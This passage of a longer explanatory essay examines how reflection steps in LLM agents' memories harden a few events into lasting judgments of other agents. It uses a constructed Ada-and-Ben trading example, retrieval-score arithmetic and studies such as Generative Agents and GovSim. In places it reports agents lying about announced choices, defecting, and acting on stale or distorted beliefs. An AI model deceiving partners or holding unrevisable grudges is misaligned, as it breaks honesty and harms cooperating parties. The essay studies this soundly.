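# How reflection steps in AI agents produce lasting beliefs about other agents

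## Reflection steps and beliefs about other agents

Some AI agents keep a written memory and from time to time run a reflection step, in which a language model reads the stored records and writes general conclusions back into memory. Many of these conclusions are about tasks, but others are about other agents, for instance that a certain partner keeps its word or that another is untrustworthy. Such a conclusion can appear in the agent's prompt (the text the model receives) long after the events it was based on, when the agent is deciding whether to work with that partner again.

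### What an agent is, and why it needs a memory

A large language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An agent, in the sense used here, is a program that runs such a model in a loop, with a memory and a set of actions, usually among other agents of the same kind. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, break the loop into steps: the agent observes its environment, may retrieve something from memory, computes an action, receives feedback, and may update its memory. The action can be a web search, a change to a file or a message to another agent. In slightly simplified notation, they write the choice as

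a = π(o, m, Q)

where o is what the agent currently observes, m is whatever it has retrieved from memory, Q is the task, and π is the rule, here mostly the language model, that turns these into an action a. The current event and the remembered sentence enter side by side. Both reach the model as text, and nothing in the formula gives the event priority.

A language model retains nothing between calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes language models as "stateless function approximators". In each call, the model can draw only on its training and on the text in its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can process at once. The guide gives the example of a window of 128,000 tokens, at roughly four characters per token, which is too small to hold a 500,000-word book of about 670,000 tokens. An agent that runs for days accumulates more text than any fixed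 window can hold.

Larger context windows help only partly. Models routinely lose facts in the middle of a long text, according to *Agent Memory* (2026), and can often do complex reasoning over only a fraction of the advertised length. Designers therefore keep the history outside the model, in a file or a database, and copy a small selection into the prompt when the agent has to act. If an agent last met a partner forty conversations ago, that selection may be the only information it has about the partner.

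### Observations and reflections

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues introduced the form of reflection step most relevant here. They put 25 agents running on a version of ChatGPT in a small simulated town, Smallville, and let them interact for two days of game time. Each agent had a memory stream, a time-stamped list in plain English of everything it had stored. The basic entry is an observation, a record of one event that the agent perceived or took part in. The agent who works at the café might store that she is setting out the pastries, that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee, and that the refrigerator is empty. Anyone with a replay of the simulation could check these entries.

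A reflection is a general statement that the model writes from stored records and saves as a new memory. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote that Klaus Mueller, a student, "is dedicated to his research on gentrification". It inferred this from records of Klaus reading, writing and talking to a librarian, not from any single event in Smallville. The program saved the statement with pointers to the records the model cited. Reflections are stored in the same list as observations and compete with them for a place in the prompt. The model can also use them to write further reflections, so a conclusion may rest partly on an earlier one.

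Park and colleagues motivate the design by asking an agent, Klaus, which person he knows he would choose if he had to spend an hour with one of them. With observations alone, Klaus picks Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbor, because his memory records more frequent interactions with Wolfgang than with anyone else, even though the two only ever see each other in passing. With reflections, the memory also contains statements that Klaus is passionate about research and that Maria puts effort into her own research, in a different field. The model can infer a common interest from these statements, and Klaus picks Maria.

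A designer would want agents to form general statements about one another because the number of meetings is a poor guide to a relationship, and the fact that matters (a shared interest) appears in none of the individual records. Such statements also helped when Maria was asked about a birthday present for Wolfgang. Without access to reflections, she answered that she did not know what he liked, despite many interactions with him. With access, she suggested something connected with mathematical music composition.

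The overall effect of the reflection step is less clear than these examples suggest. Park and colleagues had 100 people rank interview answers by how believable they were. The full system scored 29.89 on the resulting rating scale, and a version without access to reflections scored 26.88. Both versions answered from memories of the same two simulated days, so the comparison is fairly clean. But it measured only how believable the answers seemed, not whether the reflections were accurate or whether agents with reflections cooperated more or less with each other.

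Other systems use variations of this reflection step. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes Reflexion, another system from 2023, which has an agent write a post-mortem after a failed task and places it at the start of the next attempt. In *CityReal* (2026), a simulation of city life, each agent reflects once per simulated day and adds at most three new entries, each of which must state the context in which a tendency applies. Reflection has also reached commercial products. In *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, extracts patterns and rewrites memory. Anthropic lists the patterns as recurring mistakes, common workflows and team preferences. The list doesn't include opinions about other agents, but the process is similar to the one in Smallville.

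### Judgments, warnings and grudges

A stored judgment is a reflection about another agent's character, ability or intentions. The prompts in *When Agents Lie* (2026) produce such judgments directly. Five agents play a repeated game in which they first announce a choice, "cheap" or "expensive", and then make their actual choice. In the sample round, all five announce "cheap", but Agent J chooses "expensive" and earns 6.8, while the other four earn 1.8 each. One of those four has an earlier note on J, with a trustworthiness score of 3 out of 5 and a comment that J seems cooperative but that there have been too few rounds to tell. That agent must now update the note with a one- or two-sentence assessment and a new score, where 1 means that the player "will definitely defect/lie".

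The stored judgment that J will definitely lie goes beyond the observation that J announced one thing and did another, because it covers rounds that nobody has played yet.

Here, "belief" means only a stored statement that influences what an agent does, without implying anything about inner states. Park and colleagues similarly caution that describing agents as doing things in their paper is shorthand and does not imply genuine agency. A "grudge" is a negative stored judgment about one agent that keeps lowering cooperation after that agent's behavior has improved, without implying resentment.

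A negative judgment about a partner is a grudge if it would stay the same if the partner's behavior changed. When a partner cheats and goes on cheating, a note recording this is a justified warning, and an agent without one would be worse off. Even a harsh judgment is not a grudge if the agent would revise it once the partner had kept its word for a while. But a judgment that stays in place whatever the partner does is a grudge, even if it is mild and was accurate when the agent wrote it.

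To test whether an agent's memory contains a grudge, researchers have to change the partner's behavior, make sure the agent sees the change, and wait to see whether it updates. Reading the memory at a single moment is not enough, nor is watching the agent while the partner still misbehaves, because a grudge and a warning then lead to the same actions. How long to wait is partly a matter of taste, since there is no sharp line between slow updating and a grudge. After two broken promises, a cautious agent might reasonably require several kept ones before it changes its belief.

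A stereotype is a stored judgment that an agent makes about another because of its group or role, or that singles another out without evidence that it differs from the rest. For example, an agent that has lost money to two sellers stereotypes by role if it refuses to deal with a third because it believes sellers cheat. An agent also stereotypes if it singles out one teammate as lazy when all its teammates have done equal work.

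An agent's memory of its partners can also be numerical. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) stored statistics on how useful each peer's answers had been, and the program adjusted them after every exchange. Such numbers change slightly with each result, whereas a sentence such as "this partner is untrustworthy" stays the same until the model rewrites it or writes another to counter it.

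### The Prisoner's Dilemma

To test whether a stored judgment affects cooperation, researchers need a situation in which cooperating requires a sacrifice and can be counted. They mostly use social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A common set of payoffs is as follows, with the player's own points first:

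| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent scores more by defecting, whatever its partner does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 per round, which is also less than 3.

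If the players meet only once, self-interest points to defection, but in a repeated game a player can reward or punish the partner's earlier moves. In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton used a model and a computer tournament to show how cooperation based on reciprocity can get started and compete successfully with many other strategies. Two simple strategies are useful for comparison with agents that have memories. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, so it punishes a defection once and forgives as soon as the partner cooperates. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner's first defection and then defects for the rest of the game. The usual measure of the outcome is the cooperation rate, the share of choices that are cooperative.

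### Ada and Ben

We will use one constructed example throughout. Ada and Ben are agents that trade with each other, and each trade is one round of the game above. An agent cooperates by delivering what it promised and defects by withholding it. Ada delivers in the first two rounds, but Ben has a shortage and breaks both agreements. After the second broken agreement, Ada runs a reflection step, and the model writes, "Ben is untrustworthy." The shortage ends, and Ben keeps the next eight agreements.

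After the second round, the sentence is a fair reading of the record, since Ben has kept neither of his two agreements. However, it does not mention the shortage or how little evidence there was. By the tenth round, Ben has kept eight of ten agreements, but the sentence in Ada's memory has not changed.

If Ada copied Ben's last move from the third round on, she would defect once more and then cooperate seven times, a cooperation rate of seven in eight. If she acts on the reflection and never revises it, she defects all eight times, as grim trigger would. Because Ben delivers every time, she collects 5 points a round, 40 in all, compared with 24 from steady mutual cooperation. If Ben instead plays tit for tat from the third round, Ada gets 5 points once and 1 point in each of the remaining seven rounds, 12 in all, and Ben gets 7. A grudge against a partner who can retaliate therefore leaves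 both with fewer points than steady cooperation would.

### Three claims

People who worry about reflection steps tend to fear some combination of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

**Hardening** occurs when the reflection step turns a few events that happened in particular circumstances into an unconditional statement about character. For example, "Ben broke two agreements during a shortage" becomes "Ben is untrustworthy". In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) examined 599 notes that agents wrote after users had told them to stop asking for confirmation during minor chores, and found that 93% were broader than the instruction. Those notes were about users and tasks, so they support the claim about other agents only by analogy.

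**Resistance to evidence.** Once written, the judgment persists despite contrary evidence. Ada's memory records the eight agreements Ben kept, but the sentence about him remains there too. *Honest Lying* (2026) documents something like this in agents working alone, which kept acting on false accounts of their task even though the environment presented the correct task again at every restart. One likely reason is that reflection systems save a lesson based on the agent's own judgment, with no separate check on whether it is true, as described in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026).

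The judgment an agent forms during reflection affects its later cooperation more than the events behind that judgment do. This is the hardest of the claims to establish, because events can reduce cooperation without any reflection. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the raw record of past moves, and longer records still lowered cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Reflection can also support cooperation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), two of the weaker models defected constantly without the reflection module, while several stronger ones still cooperated almost fully.

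To test this last claim directly, researchers could give two copies of Ada the same ten trades, let only one of them write "Ben is untrustworthy", and compare what they do in the eleventh. No experiment on cooperation between agents seems to have done exactly this. Liang and colleagues came closest, though they again studied users instead of partners. They gave agents either a raw transcript of an interaction or the agent's own note on it. The notes usually changed later behavior more, but on some tasks the transcripts changed it just as much.

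## How an agent writes and retrieves a judgment about a partner

In the example, Ada runs a reflection step after Ben breaks a second agreement, and the model writes "Ben is untrustworthy." The step takes several calls to the model, and each call narrows what the final sentence can be about. Park and colleagues' algorithm for Smallville shows this well, because they published the prompts and the numbers, and the other systems in this section adapt it.

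### From events to a written judgment

When the program creates a memory, it asks the model to rate the memory's importance from 1 to 10. The prompt describes 1 as purely mundane, like brushing teeth, and 10 as extremely poignant, like a break-up or a college acceptance. In the paper's examples, cleaning up a room gets a 2 and asking a crush out on a date gets an 8. The model rates each memory once, and the paper describes no step for revising the rating. If a partner's broken agreement got a high rating because it seemed dramatic at first, it keeps that rating even after the agent learns of an ordinary explanation.

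The scale measures how poignant an event is, not how much it reveals about a partner. Reliability shows mostly in dull events. A delivery that arrives as promised is about as poignant as buying groceries, while one that fails to arrive is closer to a quarrel. Park and colleagues don't report ratings for kept and broken promises, but a model is unlikely to rate them the same. The examples below assume 8 for a broken agreement and 3 for a kept one.

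These ratings also determine when the agent reflects. The program adds up the importance of the latest events and starts a reflection when the sum exceeds 150, which in Smallville happened two or three times a day. Passing the threshold takes 51 events rated 3, or 19 events rated 8. Ada's two broken agreements supply only 16 points, so most of the total has to come from the rest of her day, and something other than Ben's conduct may trigger the reflection. The eight agreements he keeps afterwards add 24 points in total, far too few to trigger another reflection on their own.

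Once the sum passes the threshold, the program gives the model the 100 most recent records and requests the three most salient high-level questions about their subjects that can be answered from them. For Klaus, the student in Smallville, the records included his reading, his conversation with a librarian and an unoccupied desk at the library. The model generated questions about what topic he was passionate about and what his relationship with Maria Lopez was. Three questions cannot cover 100 records, so much of what happened is not used after this step. The wording of each question also matters. "Is Ben a reliable partner?" and "Why did Ben run short?" are both sensible questions about Ada's two bad trades, but the first invites a verdict on Ben and the second an explanation of the events.

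The program then uses each question to search the whole memory stream, so it can retrieve earlier reflections and records older than the last 100. It numbers the statements it finds and asks the model for five high-level insights, each followed by the numbers of the statements that support it. For example, the model cited statements 1, 2, 8 and 15 for the conclusion that Klaus is dedicated to his research. The program turns these numbers into the pointers it saves with each reflection.

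The prompt specifies a fixed number of "high-level" insights. It includes no instruction to state how confident the model is or when an insight holds, and no option to write fewer insights when the evidence is thin. After the model answers, no step checks whether the cited records support the insights. The pointers to those records would make such a check possible, and a later section considers them as a safeguard.

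### Reflection trees

The second statement in the paper's sample list about Klaus, that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification, is an earlier reflection. It appears between two observations, and nothing in the list marks it as different.

Because reflections can build on earlier ones, Park and colleagues describe them as forming a tree. The leaves are observations, and the nodes above them are reflections, which become more abstract toward the top. In their example, the tree leads from Klaus's daily activities up to the statement that he is highly dedicated to his research.

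Ada's tree would have the two broken agreements as leaves and "Ben is untrustworthy" above them. A later reflection might retrieve that sentence together with the second broken agreement and conclude that Ada should find other partners. The model would cite two statements, but both come from the same trades. A judgment can therefore seem better supported as the tree grows taller, even if nothing new has happened. The section on contrary evidence discusses reflections that strengthen an initial anchor and whether this effect makes a first impression harder to change.

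The paper describes no step that revises reflections higher in the tree when the observations at the bottom change, and none that deletes a reflection or lets it expire. If Ada's program reflected again in the tenth round and the model wrote "Ben has become reliable", the old sentence would still be in the stream. The two would compete for a place in the prompt whenever Ada dealt with Ben.

Some judgments aren't based on any observations. Before the simulation started, the researchers wrote a paragraph about each agent, and the program split it into initial memories. John Lin, who keeps the pharmacy, starts with the memory that he thinks Sam Moore is a kind and nice man, though he has never seen Sam do anything. The search scores that memory the same way it scores a judgment that the model drew from a week of meetings.

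### The retrieval score

To choose which memories enter the prompt, the program gives each one a retrieval score:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

The three α's are weights, and Park and colleagues set all of them to 1.

Recency depends on the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory, not on the age of the event. Its raw value is 0.995 to the power of that number, so it halves in about 138 hours, or nearly six days. Importance is the rating from 1 to 10 that the model gave at the start. For relevance, the program turns the memory and the current query into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It then computes their cosine similarity, which is higher when the two lists point in more similar directions.

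Before adding the three values, the program rescales each of them to run from 0 to 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The agent scales recency using the lowest and highest values among the memories it is comparing, so a memory's scaled recency depends on what else the agent has stored. A memory the agent last retrieved 48 hours ago still has a raw recency of 0.79. But if the agent has retrieved every other memory in the stream more recently, its scaled recency is 0, the same as it would be after a year.

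The program then adds memories to the prompt in ranked order until the space runs out. The order matters little if all the memories fit. In a long-running agent, most do not fit, and those left out have no effect on the decision the prompt is used for.

### A worked ranking

Suppose Ada is about to trade with Ben again and her program compares four memories: the stored judgment, one of the two broken agreements, and two of the agreements Ben has kept since. The first three columns of numbers are assumptions, and the rest follow from the formula.

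| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Relevance | Scaled recency | Scaled importance | Scaled relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben is untrustworthy" | 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Broken agreement | 100 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Kept agreement (newer) | 12 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Kept agreement (older) | 24 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

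If the prompt has room for two of these, it includes the judgment and the broken agreement. Both count against Ben, and the judgment was itself drawn from the broken agreement. The kept agreements are in the stream and score fairly well on recency, but the prompt does not include them.

In this example, the judgment ranks first under any positive weights because it has the highest value on all three measures. The weights do affect the order below it. If the weight on recency is doubled, the kept agreements score 1.75 and 1.46, and both rank above the broken one. Developers can change the weights, so two systems that use the same formula may give the model different memories of Ben.

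The inputs matter more. If the model had rated the newer kept agreement 6 instead of 3, that agreement would score 1.47 and take second place from the broken agreement. A different query could have a larger effect. If the program searched for what Ben has delivered lately, the kept agreements might have a relevance of 0.8 and the judgment only 0.5, so the judgment would score 2.00, just ahead of the kept agreements at 1.87 and 1.73. If the judgment had also gone 30 hours without retrieval instead of 2, its score would drop to 1.76, and the kept agreements would lead with 2.00 and 1.84. With these numbers, it takes two changes at once to move the judgment out of first place.

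With only four memories in the stream, rescaling exaggerates small differences between them. Adding an old, trivial memory (500 hours, importance 1, relevance 0.1) changes the original four scores to 3.00, 2.29, 1.80 and 1.74. The order stays the same, but the judgment's lead over the newer kept agreement shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.2.

### Each retrieval renews the memory

Because recency counts from the last retrieval, a memory that enters the prompt becomes more likely to enter it again. For example, retrieving the two memories that fit in Ada's prompt above resets the time since their last retrieval to zero. Ada trades, Ben delivers, and the program stores a third kept agreement, again with importance 3 and relevance 0.5. The next trade comes 24 hours later.

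If storing a memory also starts its clock, the judgment, the broken agreement and the new kept agreement are now all at 24 hours, and the two older kept agreements are at 36 and 48. The judgment again scores 3.00. The broken agreement rises from 1.33 to 2.33, although the event is a day older and Ben has just delivered again. The new kept agreement scores 1.00, and the older two score 0.48 and 0.

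The rule favors whatever scored well last time, whether the news is good or bad. A kept agreement that reached the prompt would have its clock reset in the same way, and so would a reflection that Ben is reliable. The survival of a judgment about a partner therefore depends on how often the agent meets or is asked about that partner. A judgment about someone Ada never meets would slowly score lower, while one about a regular trading partner could stay fresh indefinitely.

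### What the model sees when it decides

A high-ranking memory may reach the decision only as part of a summary. When an agent in Smallville notices another agent, the program searches the observer's memories twice, first with a question about its relationship with the other agent and then with a description of what the other agent is doing. The model summarizes the results, and the program includes the summary in the prompt used to decide whether the observer should react. For example, when John Lin sees his son Eddy out walking, the summary includes the facts that Eddy is working on a composition and likes to walk around the garden when thinking about music. If the two then talk, the program also bases their lines on such summaries.

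A query about how Ada stands with Ben probably matches a stored judgment such as "Ben is untrustworthy" better than a record that Ben delivered on Tuesday. The relevance values in the table reflect this guess, which Park and colleagues did not test. The summary also compresses the information again, so when the model chooses an action, its prompt may contain only a one-sentence summary of a one-sentence judgment about the trades.

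The program can also retrieve a judgment without the facts that would put it in context, because it scores every memory separately and the paper describes no step that fetches the cited evidence along with a reflection. Something similar happened when an interviewer asked Tom, another agent in Smallville, about a Valentine's Day party. He said that he wasn't sure there was one, but that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party if it took place. The search had found his plan for the party but not the memory of hearing about it. Ada's search could likewise find the sentence about Ben without the record of his shortage.

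### What the ablation measured

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. The ablation by Park and colleagues, whose main result appeared in the previous section, had five conditions. Its ratings come from TrueSkill, a system for ranking players in multiplayer games. TrueSkill converts rankings into ratings, and two conditions with the same rating would each win about half their comparisons with each other.

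| Condition | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Answers written by human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

Removing access to reflections lowered the score by 3.0 points. Removing plans as well lowered it by another 1.2, and also removing observations lowered it by a further 4.4. All pairwise differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two conditions. Because the researchers removed the parts in one fixed order, the table does not show how much reflections would help an agent that had no plans.

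Each rater watched a replay of one agent's life and saw answers to five interview questions, one from each of five categories. The reflection category included a question about which recent acquaintance the agent would like to spend time with, which is close to choosing a partner. But the rating combines all five categories, and the others included questions that a judgment about a neighbor does little to help answer, such as what the agent would do if its breakfast were burning.

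Park and colleagues gave all versions the same memories because separate simulations would have diverged and become hard to compare, and they regard the measured differences as conservative estimates. However, this design limits what the study can show about the effect of reflection on cooperation. No agent lived through the two days without reflections, so there is no record of how such an agent would have treated the others.

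Believable answers about others can also be wrong. When asked about her neighbor Adam Smith, Yuriko described him as an economist who wrote *Wealth of Nations*, a fact the model had learned in training about the eighteenth-century author. The closest thing to a test of accuracy covered only whether one agent knew of another, and 6 of the 453 answers (1.3%) were hallucinated. The low rate suggests that agents seldom invent acquaintances, but the test did not cover their opinions of each other.

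### The Melting Pot agents

*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) studies reflection in a game where agents can harm each other. It adapts the Smallville design to Commons Harvest, an environment in DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent test environments. Agents collect apples on a grid. Apples grow back only near other apples, so a tree dies when an agent takes its last apple. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for five steps. The group does best if agents spare the last apples and use the beam against those who don't.

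The reflection step is simpler than in Smallville. It runs after every 30 observations, or about every three rounds, whatever the observations contain. The model writes three questions about those 30 observations, the program searches long-term memory with each question, and the model then writes three insights. The search again combines relevance, recency and importance, but Mosquera and colleagues gave every memory an importance of 10. (Their paper prints the recency score as e to the power of the hours passed, which would make it grow with time. Presumably they meant a decay.)

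If every memory has the same importance score, a dramatic event has no advantage over a routine one. In the worked example, the importance term would cancel out, and the scores would be 2.00 for the judgment, 0.87 and 0.73 for the kept agreements, and 0.33 for the broken agreement. The agreements Ben kept would then rank above the old one he broke, though the judgment would still come first.

The larger difference is that the prompt for choosing an action always includes the ten most recent reflections, whether or not they are relevant. Each reflection step adds three, so a judgment drops out after three or four more steps, or roughly nine to twelve rounds. It can last longer only if the model writes it again or if it has already shaped the agent's plan. In Smallville, by contrast, a judgment of any age can return if it scores high enough.

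Mosquera and colleagues ran ten simulations for each scenario, using GPT-4 to choose the actions and GPT-3.5 for most other steps. Agents without an assigned personality collected the most apples per agent. Those told to be selfish came second, and those told to be cooperative did worst, mainly because they rarely attacked anyone, even when an attack was the only way to stop another agent from stripping the trees. Personality made little difference to how often agents moved toward a tree's last apple.

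In another scenario, two of these agents shared the grid with two bots that a learning algorithm had trained to harvest without restraint and to attack. The bots collected more than the agents. Mosquera and colleagues argue that the agents should have inferred from the bots' steady overharvesting that they needed to attack them, but lacked the understanding to do so reliably. If that is right, an agent can reflect every few rounds and still miss a judgment it needs, in this case a stored warning that the bots' behavior would not improve.

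In another scenario, the researchers told all three agents from the start that one of them, Pedro, was entirely selfish, and they instructed Pedro to behave that way. The other two directed 86% of their attacks at him. This is evidence that a label can steer an agent's behavior, but not that reflection produces such labels, because the researchers supplied this one and it was true. None of the scenarios compared agents with and without reflection, so the differences in apples collected cannot be attributed to reflection.

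### Agents that share a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation whose fishing agents reflect and also talk to each other. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then learn what the others took and discuss it as a group. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the agents take more than 50 tons in total from a full lake, the stock shrinks, and below 5 tons it collapses for good.

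The agents write to memory in two ways. After a discussion, the program prompts each agent to note, from its own perspective, anything it needs to remember for its planning. In the reflection step, the model receives a numbered list of key memories and must infer high-level insights from them, citing the numbers in the same format as in Smallville. The sample list includes an agreement on a limit of 10 tons per person and a reminder about a conservation fund that another agent, Jack, has proposed. The insights are therefore based partly on what other agents promised or suggested, as well as on what they did.

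Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested could not keep the resource going. Across the fishery and two similar scenarios, the best model, GPT-4o, lasted the full twelve months in 53.3% of runs, and several smaller models never got past the first month. When the researchers removed the discussions, the agents overused the resource by 22% more. The researchers did not remove the reflection step. Models did better in the simulation if they could calculate a sustainable catch by forming a belief about what the others would do (R² = 0.82). "Belief" in that test means an estimate of how much the others will harvest, not a lasting opinion of their character.

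One of their experiments resembles Ada's situation. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine, and then a newcomer joined with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the welfare of the others. The share of runs that lasted twelve months fell to 33.3%. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large harvest in its first month and smaller ones after the others had talked to it. An agent that had judged the newcomer uncooperative in that first month would have had good reason to revise its opinion. The reported measures cover survival, harvests and equality, but not what the agents wrote about the newcomer.

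More of the memories themselves are visible in a later version of the fishery by Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. It mostly has eight agents, runs for six months and adds leaders who propose policies. The agents reflect at the end of each month, after the discussion. When an agent has to act, the program fetches ten memories according to how recent they are and which phase the simulation is in. The three designs differ in when they reflect and in how a stored judgment gets back into the prompt:

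| System | When the agent reflects | What enters the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | When recent importance exceeds 150 | The highest-scoring memories that fit |
| Mosquera and colleagues | After every 30 observations | The ten most recent reflections |
| Faulkner and colleagues | At the end of each month | Ten memories, by recency and phase |

Faulkner and colleagues print the ten memories of two agents, Julia and Luke, in the sixth month of a run with a leader who aims to do well together with the others. Luke's list for June still includes a reflection from April that the group regulates itself well "due to high trust and shared commitment to sustainability", so this judgment is still in his prompt. It is favorable and concerns the group rather than any one partner. The entry closest to a judgment of an individual in either list is Julia's note that the group appreciates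 Jack's restraint.

Repeated reflections take up much of the space. At the end of April, Julia's agent stored one reflection about the group's quota system and another about its preference for long-term management over short-term gain. At the end of May it stored both again, word for word, and all four entries are among her ten memories. Neither list records what any particular agent caught in any month. The program separately adds the latest harvest figures to the prompt, so the agents can still notice a cheat in the current month. For earlier months, the ten memories give them only general statements about the group and its agreed quotas, so an agent that had slowly been taking more would not stand out.

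These two lists come from a run in which the agents cooperated, and they may not be typical of runs that went badly. Faulkner and colleagues varied the leadership but kept the reflection step in every run. Groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long on average as groups without leaders. Because all the groups had the reflection step, the comparison doesn't show whether sentences about trust helped the agents hold back or only recorded that they had.

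## How a few events become a claim about character

A model asked for high-level insights about a partner can easily end up describing the partner's character. In Ada's case, the sentence "Ben is untrustworthy" leaves out that the evidence was only two trades, made during a shortage in the first two rounds, and that a judgment based on so little is uncertain.

Ada could use all of these details later. If she knew about the shortage, she could check whether it was over. The count would help her decide how much weight to give eight kept agreements, and the date would help her see when the failures were too old to matter much. A note that it was too early to judge would give her a reason to keep watching.

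The count alone makes a large difference. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple estimate from probability theory, puts the chance that Ben keeps his next agreement at

(kept + 1) / (total + 2)

The rule assumes that, before the first trade, Ada considers every rate of reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After two broken agreements, the estimate of Ben's reliability is 1/4, with a one in eight chance that he keeps more than half of his agreements in the long run. Both failures had the same cause, so they are arguably closer to one observation than to two. Counting them as one would raise the estimate to 1/3 and the chance to one in four. By the tenth round, Ben has kept eight of ten agreements, and the estimate is 3/4. Ada cannot make any of these updates from the stored sentence, because "untrustworthy" contains no number to change.

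Lack of space does not explain the loss, since "Ben broke both agreements in rounds 1 and 2, during a shortage" is only nine words longer. Models can also write more careful notes. In the earlier note on Agent J in *When Agents Lie*, the model mentioned that there had been too few rounds to tell.

The agent can recover the lost details only if its system keeps the original records, as Smallville's program does. Other systems replace them with summaries. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes summarization as irreversible and often lossy, and warns that it can overwrite earlier records or change whether they still count as evidence.

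### What repeated rewriting does to a memory

The best measurements of this kind of loss come from agents working alone. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied consolidation, the rewriting of many specific records into fewer general ones. A model turns records of an agent's attempts at tasks into written lessons, which go into the prompt for later tasks. The tasks included household chores and science experiments in text-based environments, simulated online shopping, and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. In the main tests, the records came from tasks the agent had already solved or contained correct solutions, so poor source material could not explain any bad lessons.

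The lessons helped at first and then became less useful. In the science environment, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined through the hundredth, regardless of the size limit on the memory. In the shopping environment, one method of writing lessons raised the success rate to 64% with 8 examples, but with 128 examples the rate was 20%, the same as with no memory.

The clearest result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without a memory. When the model consolidated all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved every puzzle, even after the researchers repeated the process 50 times. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%) by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, while the body gives 54% as the accuracy and about 46% as the failure rate. The body's figures fit the plotted result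 much better, so the abstract seems to have swapped the two.) On the household chores, updating in batches lowered performance by 17 to 38 points compared with a single pass over the same records.

To check that this was not chance, Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without a memory. Average accuracy was 58.5% without a memory, 55.1% after the first pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after the tenth. Across the ten runs, the model solved all 33 puzzles at least once without a memory, 22 with the lessons from the first pass and 20 with those from the tenth. Choosing puzzles the model could solve without a memory somewhat inflates the no-memory figures, but it doesn't affect the drop from 55.1% to 38.5%, which is about three times the typical variation between runs.

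The decline also occurred with stronger models. In another test, a coding agent managed its own memory over 400 steps and could inspect, revise and delete anything in it. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 78% without a memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than without a memory. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost all their gains. Long prompts do not seem to be the cause, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

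Zhang and colleagues also restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or do during an update, to find out which part of the process caused the damage:

| How the agent updates its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, and sees the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, and does not see the earlier ones | 70.0% |
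| Keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Smallville's reflection step is most like the second row, because it only adds statements and the model may see earlier reflections while writing new ones. A process that rewrites memory, such as Anthropic's "dreaming", is closer to the first row. Hiding the earlier lessons from an agent that only adds new ones improved accuracy by 20 points, which suggests that earlier conclusions distort later ones. If this is also true of beliefs about partners, Ada's second reflection on Ben will be worse if the model can see the first while writing it.

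However, Ada wrote "Ben is untrustworthy" in a single reflection, while most of the damage in these experiments built up over many updates. The closest comparison to her case is between the last two rows, where the information lost when the model first writes a lesson lowers performance by 6.6 points. On the 19 puzzles, a single pass over all the solutions did not lower performance. These results therefore support the claim that repeated reflection makes judgments worse more strongly than the claim that one reflection is enough to spoil them.

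### Three kinds of bad lesson

Zhang and colleagues traced the bad lessons to three causes: grouping the wrong experiences together, losing the conditions under which a lesson applies, and fitting a lesson too closely to a narrow set of examples. None of their tasks required an agent to judge a partner, so what follows about Ada and Ben is inference.

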